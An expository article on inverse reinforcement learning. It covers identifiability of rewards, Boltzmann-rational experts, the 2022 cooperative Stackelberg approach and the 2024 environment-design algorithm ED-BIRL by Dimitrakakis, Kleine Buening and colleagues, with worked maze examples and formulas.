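# Christos Dimitrakakis and Thomas Kleine Buening on learning rewards by choosing the environment

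## Why behaviour in one environment does not reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they act. A learner watches an expert do a task, assumes that the expert does it more or less well, and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores how desirable each situation is) that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and a program searches for the behaviour that maximises it, but for many tasks the reward is hard to specify. Learning the reward should also help more than copying the behaviour when the learner faces situations in which it never saw the expert act, because it can work out what to do from what the expert wants.

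A reward that fits behaviour in one environment can fail badly in another. Christos Dimitrakakis, a computer scientist at the University of Neuchâtel, and Thomas Kleine Buening, who did a doctorate with Dimitrakakis at the University of Oslo from 2021 to 2024, have worked on one remedy, which is to let the learner influence the situation it observes. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, made the learner a partner in a shared task. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the learner select the environments in which the expert demonstrates. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the first paper in 2022 and the second in 2024.

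### A maze with three goals

Both papers describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, such as the squares of a maze, and actions, such as a step to the left. Its transition probabilities, or dynamics, fix where each action leads. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

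V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

An optimal policy has the highest value that the dynamics permit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a maze with three goal squares and some lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so an observer who watches the expert only in this maze never learns where the other two goals are.

In a simplified version, a person stands at a junction from which three one-way corridors lead to goals A, B and C, at distances of 3, 6 and 8 steps. After reaching a goal, the person stays there and collects its reward at every step from then on. All other squares have reward 0, and γ is 0.9. From the junction, a goal with reward R at a distance of d steps is worth 10 × 0.9^d × R. Each goal has reward 1, but the learner does not know this. In a second maze, a builder has lengthened the corridor to A.

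| Goal | Steps in first maze | Value | Steps in second maze | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7.29 | 12 | 2.82 |
| B | 6 | 5.31 | 6 | 5.31 |
| C | 8 | 4.30 | 8 | 4.30 |

In the first maze the person walks to A every time. If the person is choosing optimally, the learner can conclude only that B's reward is at most 1.37 times A's and C's at most 1.69 times A's, however many walks it observes. B might be as good as A, worthless, or something the person would go out of their way to avoid.

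A reward function is feasible if the observed behaviour would be optimal under it. Here, "only A counts" is as feasible as the true reward, but the difference matters when someone uses the inferred reward in another environment. In the second maze, a learner that assumes only A counts walks twelve steps to A for a value of 2.82, when going to B would have given 5.31. Its regret, the value lost by not following the best policy, is 2.49, nearly half of the value available.

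Watching the person in the second maze would have prevented this. The person walks to B there, so B's reward must be at least 0.53 times A's, and the first maze shows that it is at most 1.37 times A's. C's reward still has only an upper limit, and finding a lower limit would require a separate maze.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some gaps in the learner's knowledge of the reward do not matter. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) identify these by asking whether two reward functions could ever lead to different behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units. Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises the value of every policy by exactly c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states therefore rank policies identically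 in any environment. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity produced by such positive affine transformations representational unidentifiability, and they regard it as superficial. They include a special case under the same heading, the reward that is equal everywhere. It makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out, and they do not require a learner to recognise it.

Dimitrakakis and Kleine Buening call the harmful kind of unidentifiability "experimental unidentifiability": different rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In their grid-world example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also mildly rewarding and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. After the walls are moved, the agent's behaviour shows that it does value y,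 and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

The geometry behind this goes back to a theorem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000. A policy π is optimal for a reward vector R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a those under always taking action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, so the inequality means that the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the observed action as under any alternative. These conditions are linear in R. Each environment adds its own conditions, and the feasible rewards are those that satisfy all of them. Observing the same behaviour in the same environment again only repeats conditions the learner already has, so it doesn't narrow the set of feasible rewards. In *Invariance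 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

### Learning from an imperfect expert

So far the person has made no mistakes. Real demonstrators do, and a learner that insists on perfect optimality may find that a single slip rules out the true reward. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the expert chooses better actions more often and costly mistakes are rare:

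π(a | s) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number c sets how rational the expert is. At c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows its behaviour approaches the optimum. In the first maze, a walker with c = 1 enters A's corridor on 84% of walks, B's on 12% and C's on 4%. A learner who watched many walks could infer something about B and C from these suboptimal choices. At c = 5 the walker enters B's corridor only about once in 20,000 walks, so the learner has almost no chance to do this.

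Bayesian IRL uses the model to infer the reward. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability. After each demonstration, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. For example, a learner watching a walker with c = 5 might start with even odds on "only A has reward 1" and "all three goals have reward 1". A hundred walks to A in the first maze lower the probability of the second hypothesis only from 50% to 49.9%. One walk to B in the second maze then favours the second hypothesis by more than a million to one.

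Dimitrakakis had worked on this approach a decade before his papers with Kleine Buening. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the problem in decision theory of finding out what someone prefers and by how much. They placed a prior on the demonstrator's rationality as well as on the reward, so that the learner could allow for the demonstrator's mistakes. In random MDPs and mazes, policies computed from the inferred reward outperformed the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward. But their learner could not influence the environment. They did not pursue the design of informative experiments, but called it "a very interesting direction".

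People may not behave as the formula predicts. In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the announcement of an ICML 2024 workshop, organisers Kleine Buening, Harshit Sikchi, Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha and Lirong Xia wrote that current approaches to aligning AI with human intentions mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. They listed assumptions about how rationally people decide, how they form beliefs and how alike they are, and said the alignment literature has mostly neglected the role of these assumptions. The criticism also applies to Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis's own 2022 and 2024 papers, which both use the Boltzmann model. Kleine Buening has since moved towards language models, and *Publications and Preprints* lists a 2025 paper on strategyproof reinforcement learning from human feedback and a 2026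 paper on aligning language models from user interactions.

### What several environments can settle

Amin and Singh first considered an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of d states and who sees the agent's complete policy each time. This experimenter can identify the reward to accuracy ε, up to shift and scale, in O(log(d/ε)) experiments.

The procedure uses a pair of binary searches. The experimenter first pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each, one that keeps it there and one that moves it to the paired state. The agent's choice shows which of the two states it values more. With d states, one experiment can compare d/2 pairs at once, so a knockout finds the best state in about log₂ d rounds, and a similar knockout finds the worst. Every remaining state then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state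 with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range for α, in all states in parallel, to approximate the value at which the agent is indifferent, which determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody can build arbitrary dynamics. A maze builder can add walls but cannot make one step carry a mouse from the bottom corner to the top. The guarantee is much weaker for an experimenter confined to a fixed set of environments. The reward may stay ambiguous even after the experimenter has tried them all, so the aim is to quickly shrink the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour. Their greedy rule picks the environment that removes the most volume from that set in the worst case. It comes close to the best reduction any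 strategy could guarantee, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

They tested the rule on 10 × 10 grid mazes in which one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two random schemes. The best method that used a single maze never got its largest error below 5. The simulated agents acted perfectly and showed their whole policy, which makes all the methods look better than they would in practice.

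*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a published sequel by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), added a known task-specific reward to the person's private one. The logarithmic guarantee still holds if the agent chooses its own tasks. If it doesn't, identifying the private reward is impossible in general, and the researchers could only limit how often the agent errs.

A second line of work asked when environments that are given rather than chosen are enough to determine the reward. It assumes that the expert gets a small bonus for varying its actions (entropy regularisation), which yields a close relative of the Boltzmann policy, and it lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much of the reward a single environment leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward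 consists of n × k numbers, and the expert's policy fixes n × (k − 1) of them. The learner can set the remaining n numbers, one per state, freely and still find a reward that explains the policy perfectly. Two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. They also determine its scale, provided that the learner knows the strength of the bonus, because how sharply the expert favours the better action depends on the size of the rewards.

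Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". With n states, the two environments have 2n unknown state values between them, and one degree of freedom, the constant, always remains. They therefore stack the matrices I − γT for every action in both environments, where T holds the transition probabilities for that action, and check whether the result has rank 2n − 1. The two experts' policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if it does. Randomly generated dynamics with 18 states passed in all 100 trials. Two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped also passed.

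If the state includes something that the expert's actions cannot influence, such as the weather or a stock market, the reward cannot be identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the expert's behaviour in the observed environments also yields optimal behaviour in one particular new environment. In a grid world with wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to act optimally under any other wind, although the reward remained ambiguous.

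The rank test also assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why this matters with a two-state example in which actions make no difference in one environment and almost none in the other. The pair passes the rank test, yet the negative of the true reward explains both experts nearly perfectly, so a learner with a finite number of demonstrations could easily settle on it. In a third environment, where actions do matter, that learner would seek out what the expert avoids. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose a graded measure of how much two environments differ, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected.

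In this second line of work, the environments are given. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, including Dimitrakakis, point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this work left open how a learner should select environments when every demonstration takes up an expert's time.

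## Learning a partner's goal while working together

A learner that works on a task with the expert changes the expert's environment by acting in it. Kleine Büning and colleagues built their 2022 paper on this idea. In their leading example, a person tries to reach a target in a maze while the learner unlocks doors. They share this goal, but only the person knows where the target is.

### How the game works

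The model is an MDP with two agents. In each state the learner and the expert act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. They share one reward function, which only the expert knows, and both know the transition probabilities. They play a series of episodes, each in three steps:

1. The learner commits to a policy for the whole episode.
2. The expert sees this policy and responds with one of its own.
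3. Both carry out their policies, and the learner observes the expert's response.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. In the easier version, the learner sees the expert's complete policy, including what the expert would do in states it never reached. In the harder version, the learner sees only which states came up and what the expert did in them. It never sees a reward, even after the episode ends. The learner's regret for an episode is the gap in value between the best possible commitment and the one it made.

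Committing to a policy amounts to designing an environment. Suppose the learner's policy unlocks the north door of some square with probability 0.3. The expert knows this, so for the expert "go north" is an action that works 30% of the time, just as it would be in a maze with an unreliable door and no partner. In general, if the learner takes action a in state s with probability π¹(a | s), the expert's action b leads to state s′ with probability

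P_π¹(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π¹(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The expert therefore faces an ordinary single-agent MDP with these dynamics. If the learner commits to a different policy, the dynamics change but the states, actions and reward stay the same, so the learner can treat each response as a demonstration in a new environment. If the expert responds optimally, the linear test for feasible rewards still applies with P_π¹ as the dynamics, and each episode adds a new set of inequalities.

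In an earlier and better-known model, a human and a robot also both earn the human's reward, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the best pair of policies, in which the human often has reason to teach. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that has watched then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 would do best alone by making two staples, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve such games and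 found teaching in the solutions to larger problems too.

In the 2022 game, the expert chooses the best response for the current episode without trying to teach, and leaves any search for information to the learner. A real partner might well try to teach, like the person with the paperclips. A learner that applied the linear test to actions chosen to teach could rule out the true reward.

### A single response that identifies the reward

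Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper assumes that the learner's policies can give the expert any dynamics. Then, for every true reward, the learner can commit to a policy to which the expert has an optimal response that only positive affine transformations of the true reward can explain.

The construction is easiest to follow with three states and a true reward of (0, 1, 2). The learner's commitment gives the expert two actions, which lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with these probabilities:

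| From | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| State 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| State 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

Suppose the expert responds with b₁ in every state. Since b₁ has the same effect everywhere, the states differ in value only by their own rewards, and the learner can compare the two actions by the expected reward of the next state. Choosing b₁ in state 1 implies that (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 is at least r₁/6 + 2r₂/3 + r₃/6, which simplifies to r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂. The choice in state 2 implies r₁ + r₃ ≤ 2r₂, so r₁ + r₃ = 2r₂. The choice in state 3 implies r₃ ≥ r₁. The three rewards are therefore evenly spaced and do not decrease, so they are either (0, 1, 2) up to shift and scale or constant, and no observation can exclude a constant reward.

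This has limited use because the learner would need to know the true reward already to build the environment that identifies it. Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can also create any dynamics, can start without knowing the reward but needs a series of experiments. Kleine Büning and colleagues themselves call the assumption that the learner can create any dynamics "very strong".

A further difficulty, which they do not discuss, is that the expert has no reason to choose b₁ everywhere. In state 1, b₁ leads to an expected reward of 1 at the next step, and so does b₂, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 = 1. The two actions are also equally good in state 2. The expert has a preference only in state 3, where b₂ yields just 1/3. An optimal expert might therefore choose b₂ in state 1 and b₁ in the other two. The learner could then conclude that 2r₂ ≥ r₁ + r₃, but not that the two sides are equal. Many other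 rewards would remain feasible, such as (0, 3, 1), under which state 2 is the best instead of state 3.

The problem gets worse with more states. With N states, the construction makes the expert indifferent between b₁ and b₂ in N − 1 of them. The expert can break these ties in 2^(N−1) ways, but the reward is identified only if it chooses b₁ in all of these states or b₂ in all of them. With ten states, that is 2 ways out of 512. Any construction that identifies the reward needs ties, because if the expert strictly prefers its action in every state, any reward close enough to the true one explains its behaviour just as well.

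The ties matter for Corollary 2, which applies the theorem. A learner that does not know the true reward can build the ideal environment for a candidate reward and see how the expert responds. The learner accepts the candidate if only transformations of it can explain the response, and otherwise rejects it. According to the corollary, this check takes a single episode.

Acceptance is sound, because the true reward is always feasible and so must be among those transformations, but the learner can reject a correct candidate. Suppose the candidate (0, 1, 2) is correct. If the expert happens to choose b₂ in state 1 and b₁ elsewhere, (0, 3, 1) remains feasible, and the learner rejects the candidate. It should reject a candidate only if the response would be suboptimal under it, and treat a response that fits both the candidate and other rewards as inconclusive. Repeating the episode helps if the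 expert breaks ties at random, since the learner will soon have seen both actions in the tied states and can infer that they are equally good. It does not help if the expert always breaks ties the same way.

### Acting on the best guess

Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm for optimal experts whose complete policy is visible, which does not require full control over the dynamics. After each episode, the learner collects the inequalities from every response so far and uses linear programming to find a reward that satisfies them, maximising a randomly drawn linear function so that the pick varies. It considers only non-negative rewards that sum to 1, which is enough because every reward has an equivalent of this form. If the pick is the constant reward, the learner draws again.

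The learner then computes the best pair of policies for the two agents under the reward it picked, and commits to its own policy from that pair. If it picked the right reward, it could not have committed to a better policy, because an optimal expert will respond with the other policy in the pair or one that is equally good.

The learner's average regret provably converges to zero with probability 1, assuming that the expert responds optimally and breaks ties at random. The proof also assumes that whenever the best joint plan under a guessed reward is not the best under the true reward, the expert has some optimal response to the learner's half of the plan that the guess cannot explain. Each time the learner commits to its half of such a plan, the expert's response therefore has some chance of ruling out the guess, along with every other reward that predicts the same responses. There are finitely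 many such groups of rewards, so the learner eventually runs out of bad guesses. However, the number of groups can be enormous, and the proof gives no rate of convergence.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that the learner always chooses what looks best under its current guess and never gives up reward to gain information. This can fail when the last assumption does not hold. Suppose two goals are worth 1 and 2, and the learner can open the door to either one at once, or both doors after a short delay. Whichever goal the learner guesses is better, opening only that door looks best, and the expert walks through it. The learner never sees the expert choose between the goals, so it keeps guessing, even though one slightly slower episode with both doors open would show it which is better.

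### Experts who make mistakes

When the expert is Boltzmann-rational, the learner uses Bayesian IRL to infer the reward and the rationality parameter c together, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had done. A surprising action may mean that the expert's reward differs from the learner's estimate, or only that the expert is careless, and the learner has to weigh the two explanations. It computes the probability of each action in the environment that the learner's commitment created at the time. The prior is uniform over non-negative rewards that sum to 1, and exponential over c. Fixing the sum matters because otherwise doubling every reward and halving c would predict the same behaviour. The learner approximates the posterior by drawing samples from it, averages them, and plans as if the averages were the true values, so this version is greedy too.

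Planning is harder with an expert who makes mistakes. Suppose the expert chooses between a reward of 2 and a branch where the learner's policy sets the reward to 1 or 0. At c = 1, if the branch is worth 1, the expert takes the 2 with a probability of 73.1%, and the expected reward is 1.731. If the branch is worth 0, that probability rises to 88.1% and the expected reward to 1.762. So the learner should commit to a reward of 0 in the branch, even though a reward of 1 would be better once the expert is there. Below a c of about 0.88, the expert is careless enough that the learner should set the branch's reward to 1 instead, to reduce the loss from each mistake.

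Theorem 3 generalises the example by showing that, if the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to any strictly increasing function of their value, there are games in which no commitment is best from every state. Standard planning methods, which work backwards from later states to earlier ones, rely on there being such a commitment. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore offer an approximation that tracks two sets of values, one that allows for the expert's mistakes and one that the expert uses when it plans. In simulations, this did better than committing to half of the best joint plan. The advantage was largest for the least rational experts and almost disappeared at c = 20.

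Dimitrakakis had encountered the same obstacle in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), written with Parkes and colleagues, where there may be no policy that is best from every state. In that paper, an AI and a human both know the reward, but the human is wrong about the dynamics. For example, a driver may overestimate the risk of accidents in the fast lanes and keep overriding the car. The AI knows both the true dynamics and what the human believes them to be, and it commits to a policy first. In simulated highway driving, an AI that allowed for the driver's error did considerably better than one that assumed the driver's beliefs were correct. In the 2022 game, the two agents agree about the dynamics, but one of them does not know the reward.

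The 2017 paper also introduced a measure of an agent's power over the environment. An agent's influence is the most it can change the probabilities of the next state by switching its own action while the other agent's action stays the same. In the form used in 2022, the learner's influence is

I = max Σ_s′ |P(s′ | s, a, b) − P(s′ | s, a′, b)|

where the maximum is over all states s, learner actions a and a′, and expert actions b. It lies between 0 and 2. If the learner's influence is 0, its commitments change nothing and the problem is ordinary IRL in one environment. If the expert's influence is 0, its actions reveal nothing about the reward. Between the extremes, the number is a poor guide to how much the learner can find out, since a learner with full control of one door scores as high as a learner with full control of every door.

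### Experiments with simulated partners

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their algorithms in a game called Maze-Maker and in random MDPs. In Maze-Maker, the agents steer a cart through a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, each of which disappears once collected. At every step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the expert tries to move it. The move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring cell. With 49 positions and 8 combinations of remaining rewards, the game has 392 states. The random MDPs had 200 states and four actions for each agent.

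The experiments compared the interactive learner with standard IRL, which used only the expert's behaviour under the learner's first, randomly chosen commitment. When the experts were optimal and the learner saw their complete policies, the interactive learner had clearly lower regret after just a few episodes, averaged over 5 runs. Another test, averaged over 10 runs, used Boltzmann-rational experts (c = 10), and the learner saw only the states visited and the actions taken. More observations from the first environment also improved the standard learner's estimate, but observations from new environments helped much more.

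These results are good evidence that several environments reveal more about the expert's goal than one does. They do not show that the learner chose its environments well, because the experiments did not include, for comparison, a learner that committed to a new random policy in each episode. Maze-Maker may also suit a greedy learner unusually well. The learner always has to unlock two doors, so even a greedy commitment leaves the expert with a choice. All the experts were computer programs that behaved as the learner assumed.

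### Open questions

The authors ask whether it is possible to prove upper and lower bounds on the regret for particular games, and expect such bounds to depend on how much the learner controls the transitions. They would also like to extend the game to a learner that does not announce its policy, so that the expert sees only its actions as they happen, and to develop algorithms for large or continuous state spaces and real-world applications.

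Others have since proved bounds for simpler games. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, study a cooperative game in which the follower knows the reward and always responds optimally, and the leader sees both the responses and noisy rewards. If the leader can imitate the follower, its total regret over T rounds grows only as fast as log² T. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. They call this the "curse of expertise". For example, if a human driver always swerves in time, a self-driving car does not find out that its manoeuvres are dangerous. In their worst case the responses carry no useful information, so a learner that saw only responses, as in the 2022 game, could do no better.

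In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a problem closer to the 2022 one, in which a leader must infer an error-prone follower's reward from the follower's actions alone. They prove that in some games a leader that sticks to one policy cannot reliably learn to play well, however long it watches. If the leader instead chooses policies for the information it expects from them, its loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length can grow exponentially with the follower's rationality and the size of its rewards. In a simulated anti-poaching game, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including a leader that picked policies at random. Each of their games lasts a single move, and they leave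 games with many states, like the one from 2022, as an open problem.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also suggest using their idea outside shared tasks when demonstrations are expensive, by collecting them in slight variations of the target environment.

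## Choosing mazes that show what the expert wants

In their 2024 paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues took up this suggestion. The learner selects an environment, the expert now demonstrates the task there alone, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. The environments differ only in their dynamics, and the learner must choose from an allowed set. For a maze, the set might contain every layout a builder can make by moving obstacles. For a driving task, a different car, place or time of day would count as a different environment. Users can also build a few new environments before each round and let the learner choose among those, so the set need not be complete at the start.

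In the cooperative game, the learner created new environments only as a side effect of trying to do the task well, so it could keep opening one door and never see the expert choose between two goals. The new framework doesn't penalize the learner when a demonstration earns little reward, so the learner can wall off a goal just to see where the expert goes instead.

### Where the learner expects to lose most

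The learner chooses environments by how much its uncertainty about the reward would cost if it had to act there itself. Suppose it followed policy π in environment T. Its Bayesian regret is its regret averaged over the reward functions it still considers possible:

BR(T, π) = E_R[V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)]

Here V(R, T, π) is the value of the policy if the reward is R, V*(R, T) is the value of the best policy for R, and E_R is the average over the learner's posterior. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. It then picks the environment in which this lowest figure is highest:

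max_T min_π BR(T, π)

This maximin rule selects the environment where even the best policy under current beliefs is expected to lose most.

For example, suppose a walk ends at the first goal square the person reaches, and there is no discounting. The learner knows that square A is worth 1 and that staying put is worth 0. Square B is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. In one of the two allowed mazes, A is open and nearer than B. In the other, a wall blocks the way to A.

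| Maze | Plan | Regret if B is +1 | Regret if B is −1 | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A open | Go to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A walled off | Go to B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A walled off | Stay put | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the open maze, going to A is best whatever B is worth, so the lowest regret is 0. In the walled maze, both plans have an expected regret of 1/2, and choosing between them at random does no better. The learner therefore picks the walled maze. A demonstration there is also more useful, because a person who acts optimally walks to B if it is worth +1 and stays put if it is worth −1. A person in the open maze who takes the shorter of two equally good walks goes to A in either case.

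Now suppose that B is worth either 1 or 0. The learner is just as uncertain as before, but in the walled maze, going to B is now the best plan if B is worth 1 and as good as staying put if B is worth 0. The lowest regret is therefore 0 in both mazes, so the rule gives the learner no reason to prefer either. The rule ignores uncertainty that cannot affect performance in any allowed environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this an advantage, because learning the rewards of squares that no optimal policy would visit wastes demonstrations.

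A rule based on uncertainty alone can go badly wrong. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested one that picked the starting square from which the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Their grid had a "jail" square that nobody could leave. The expert acted at random there because no action made a difference, so the rule picked the jail every time. Starting in the jail has a Bayesian regret of 0, since all policies do equally well there.

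For the same reason, regret is close to 0 in a maze where the expert is boxed in. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their rule generally picks environments the expert can solve. But the regret depends on the learner's beliefs, and the learner does not know where the goals are, so a maze can have high regret even if the expert can't reach any of the real goals.

### What zero regret guarantees

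Lemma 4.1 of the 2024 paper states that if the maximin regret is 0, then the posterior mean, the average of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities, yields an optimal policy in every allowed environment.

The proof relies on the fact that value is linear in reward. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times the expected discounted number of visits, and the visits do not depend on the reward. Averaging a policy's value over the candidate rewards therefore gives its value under the average reward R̄. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret must then be the optimal policy for R̄, and its regret is

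min_π BR(T, π) = E_R[V*(R, T)] − V*(R̄, T)

In the walled maze, the best plan is worth 1 if B is worth +1 and 0 if B is worth −1, for an average of 1/2. Under the average reward, B is worth 0, so no plan is worth more than 0, and the difference is again 1/2. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the reward before acting.

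Regret is never negative, so if its average over the candidates is 0, it is 0 for each candidate with positive probability. The optimal policy for R̄ is then optimal for all of these candidates, including the true reward if the learner has not wrongly excluded it. If this holds in every allowed environment, the lemma follows.

In their ICML talk, Kleine Buening and colleagues showed how the learner uses the average reward to choose a maze when the candidates are not equally likely. In their example, two candidates have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and γ is 0.9. In the first maze, one policy is best for both, so the regret is 0. In the second, the best policy for the average reward is a six-step route that suits the more likely candidate but collects nothing under the other, for which a twelve-step route would have been best. The regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085 (the slides give 0.06),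 so the learner picks the second maze.

The lemma's guarantee covers only the allowed environments. Take the case where B is worth 1 or 0 and the regret is 0 in both mazes. Someone then builds a third maze with A walled off and a new square C open, which is known to be worth 0.6. Under the average reward, B is worth 0.5, so the learner goes to C. If B is worth 1, the learner loses 0.4. A demonstration in the original walled maze could have helped prevent this, since a person who always walks to B probably values it, but the learner had no reason to request one.

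Unless the maximin regret is 0 from the start, no finite number of demonstrations can bring it to exactly 0. Under the Boltzmann model, every action has some probability under every reward, so demonstrations can make a candidate reward less likely but never exclude it. A small regret still limits the loss, by the same argument. If the maximin regret is ε and the true reward has posterior probability p, the policy based on the average reward loses at most ε/p in any allowed environment. For example, with a regret of 0.01 and a probability of one half, the loss is at most 0.02.

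Neither version comes with an estimate of how many demonstrations the learner will need. Villin and colleagues say the 2024 method has been shown to save demonstrations only in experiments, without theoretical guarantees.

### The algorithm step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the maximin rule with Bayesian IRL in an algorithm called ED-BIRL, short for environment design for Bayesian IRL. It works as follows:

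1. The learner starts with the set of allowed environments, a prior over reward functions and a budget of m rounds.
2. At the start of each round, it draws a sample of reward functions from its current posterior. In the first round, this is the prior.
3. It gives each reward in the sample equal weight and uses the sample in place of the full posterior, which is too complicated to compute exactly.
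4. It searches for the environment with the highest minimum regret under the sampled rewards.
5. The expert demonstrates the task there, and the learner records the trajectory together with the environment.
6. After m rounds, the learner runs Bayesian IRL on all the demonstrations and returns the result.

Combining demonstrations from different environments requires only a small change to ordinary Bayesian IRL. Once the reward and the dynamics are given, the demonstrations are independent, so the learner can multiply their probabilities:

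P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i Π_(s,a)∈τ_i π(a | s; R, T_i)

The first product runs over the rounds and the second over the states and actions in each round's trajectory τ_i. The last factor is the Boltzmann probability of the expert's action in that round's environment T_i. As in the cooperative game, the learner can infer the parameter c along with the reward.

In the walled maze, where B is worth either +1 or −1, an expert with c = 2 walks to B 88% of the time if it is worth +1 and 12% of the time if it is worth −1. After seeing one walk to B, the learner gives +1 a probability of 88%, and the lowest regret in that maze falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A second walk to B raises the probability to 98% and lowers the regret to 0.018.

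### Searching for the maximin environment

The fourth step is the hardest, because the number of environments can be enormous. If there are 50 states and a builder can choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities for each, there are about 6 × 10⁵⁸ possible environments. ED-BIRL makes use of the builder's ability to choose independently for each state. It adapts value iteration, the standard method of computing optimal values by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

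The learner keeps one table of state values for each sampled reward and one for their average R̄. For each state s in turn, it picks the transition probabilities T_s that maximise

E_R[max_a Σ_s′ T_s(s′ | a)·V_R(s′)] − max_b Σ_s′ T_s(s′ | b)·V_R̄(s′)

The first term is what an agent that knew the reward could expect from the next state, and the second is what the learner could expect if it planned with the average. The learner updates the value of s in every table and repeats this for all the states, sweep after sweep, until the values settle. It then returns the environment made up of its latest choices. With 50 states and 15 options each, a sweep compares only 750 options.

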